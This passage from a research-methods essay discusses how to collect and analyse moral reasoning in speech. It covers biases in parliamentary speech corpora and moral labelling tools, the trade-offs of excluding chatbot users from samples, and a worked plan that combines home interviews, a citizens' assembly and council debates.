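Both teams built their collections to train speech recognition software, and their selection of passages could bias a study of moral speech. They compared a program's transcript of each short segment with the official one, and Asonitis and colleagues discarded segments in which 30% or more of the characters differed. Segments that editors had tidied heavily or that the software transcribed wrongly are most likely to fail, and these probably include more unscripted speech and dialect than the segments that pass. In EuroSpeech, 95% of the matched hours from Germany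 meet the same standard but only 54% of those from France, though weak speech recognition can also lower the figure. It is safer to use these collections to locate sessions and then go back to the full recordings.

WorldSpeech entries include the source and date but not the speaker's name, so researchers can't weight by speaker or count how many people gave a particular reason. *ParlaSpeech 3.0* (2025) is smaller, at about 6,000 hours from the Croatian, Czech, Polish and Serbian parliaments, but it includes speaker details from ParlaMint, a collection of transcripts from 29 European national and regional parliaments. ParlaSpeech also marks where a program predicts filled pauses such as "um", which could help separate unscripted speech from speech read aloud.

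Asonitis and colleagues found that many governments restrict access to recordings, publish no transcripts or take recordings offline. Interviews may be the only option in those countries and in countries where members can't speak freely.

The tools for finding moral passages cover even fewer languages. According to *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026), texts with moral labels, which are needed to train programs, exist almost exclusively in English. Exceptions include *Moral Framing in Politics (MFiP)* (2025), which provides labelled German parliamentary debates, and *MFTCXplain* (2025), which has labelled tweets in English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese. Simonsen and Widmann (2025) developed moral word lists in several languages for parliamentary speeches on immigration from eight Western democracies over six decades.

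Translating an English word list is risky. Stecker and Hopp scored the same manifestos twice, once in the original language with a translated list and once in English with the original list. The correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from zero to just over 0.5. An apparent moral difference between Spain and the Netherlands could therefore come from the lists. A collector working in several languages should have native speakers label a sample in each language and compare their labels with the program's.

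### Whether keeping AI out keeps people out

Insulating a sample from AI by excluding chatbot users makes it less representative, since many of them are young. Suppose half of a town's adults are under 45, and a researcher interviews 50 younger and 50 older residents. If 40 of the younger ones and 15 of the older ones are heavy chatbot users, excluding them leaves 10 younger people and 35 older ones. Weighting these 45 people to restore the balance gives an effective sample size of 31. A more serious problem is that the 10 younger people, who use chatbots little or not at all, have to represent everyone under 45.

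Keeping chatbots out of the room has no such effect, because a 25-year-old who leaves her phone in the kitchen for 45 minutes is still in the sample. Some people need a device, to communicate or translate, for example, and a rule without exceptions would exclude them. A human interpreter or assistant can replace the device in most of these cases.

The remaining conflict is largely about money. Suppose the same budget pays for either 120 interviews in a university seminar room or 40 in people's homes. If few carers and shift workers can get to the university, and their absence shifts the result by 10 points, the larger sample's typical error will be about 11 points once chance is included. The home interviews, if they have no such bias, will have a typical error of about 8 points, so the smaller sample is better. If the bias were only 3 points, the larger sample would be better.

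Parliamentary exchanges cost almost nothing to collect. Spending more cannot make them representative of the public, but they are useful when combined with other sources.

### A collection plan for one town

Suppose a researcher wants to know what the town's adults think the council owes people who sleep rough, and how they justify those views. The plan below combines three settings.

1. **Home interviews.** The researcher draws addresses at random and interviews 60 residents for 45 minutes each, with phones in another room. She recruits another 12 people through the shelter, because the address list can't reach them, and reports their answers separately. The interviews contribute everyday judgements and an estimate of how common each reason is. They also record how much each person uses chatbots.
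2. **A weekend assembly.** A lottery selects 40 other residents, who sit at five tables of eight with a microphone on each. Recording begins with the introductions, before any expert speaks. The assembly contributes considered views, and shows which reasons survive objections. With the same correlation within tables as before, the 40 members are worth about 24 independent ones by the end, so this part can't provide reliable percentages.
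3. **Council debates.** The researcher takes replies and interruptions, but not prepared speeches, from video of the council's debates on homelessness since December 2022. These contribute the justifications that 20 councillors offer in public. Debates from before ChatGPT provide a comparison.

The interviews total 54 hours. The assembly's five tables, each with ten hours of discussion, add 50 hours, and the council exchanges add perhaps another six. At four hours of work per hour of speech, one person would need about 11 weeks to transcribe all 110 hours carefully. A smaller project could drop the assembly and keep the interviews and council exchanges.

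Two people then label the reasons in every transcript without knowing which setting it came from, unless the content reveals it. They count how many people give each reason, not how often it comes up.

Suppose that 21 of the 60 residents, 15 of the 40 assembly members in their introductions and 8 of the 20 councillors say the council would be breaking a promise. Each result has a weakness. The residents may have wanted to please the interviewer, the assembly members had volunteered to spend a weekend on the subject, and the councillors want votes. These weaknesses differ, so they are unlikely to have produced the same reason three times. If each setting had an independent 20% chance of making a rare reason look common, the chance of all three doing so would be 0.2³, or 0.8%.

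That calculation fails if the settings share a source of error. The speakers may all have read the same leaflet or asked the same chatbot, or the two people labelling the transcripts may find promises where there are none. Keeping the three groups of speakers separate helps, as does saving chatbots' answers to the interview questions. A second pair of readers can relabel a sample to check the labels.

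Disagreement between the settings is informative too. If 11 councillors say it is another ward's turn but only two of the 60 residents do, the argument may be one that politicians find useful and few people make at home. The researcher should keep it but describe it as a public justification.

She also shouldn't average the three figures for the broken promise (35%, 38% and 40%), because they describe different people in different roles. The estimate for the town is the 35% from the interviews, with a margin of error of about 12 points. The other two figures make it more believable that the reason is common in the town and isn't a product of the interviews.
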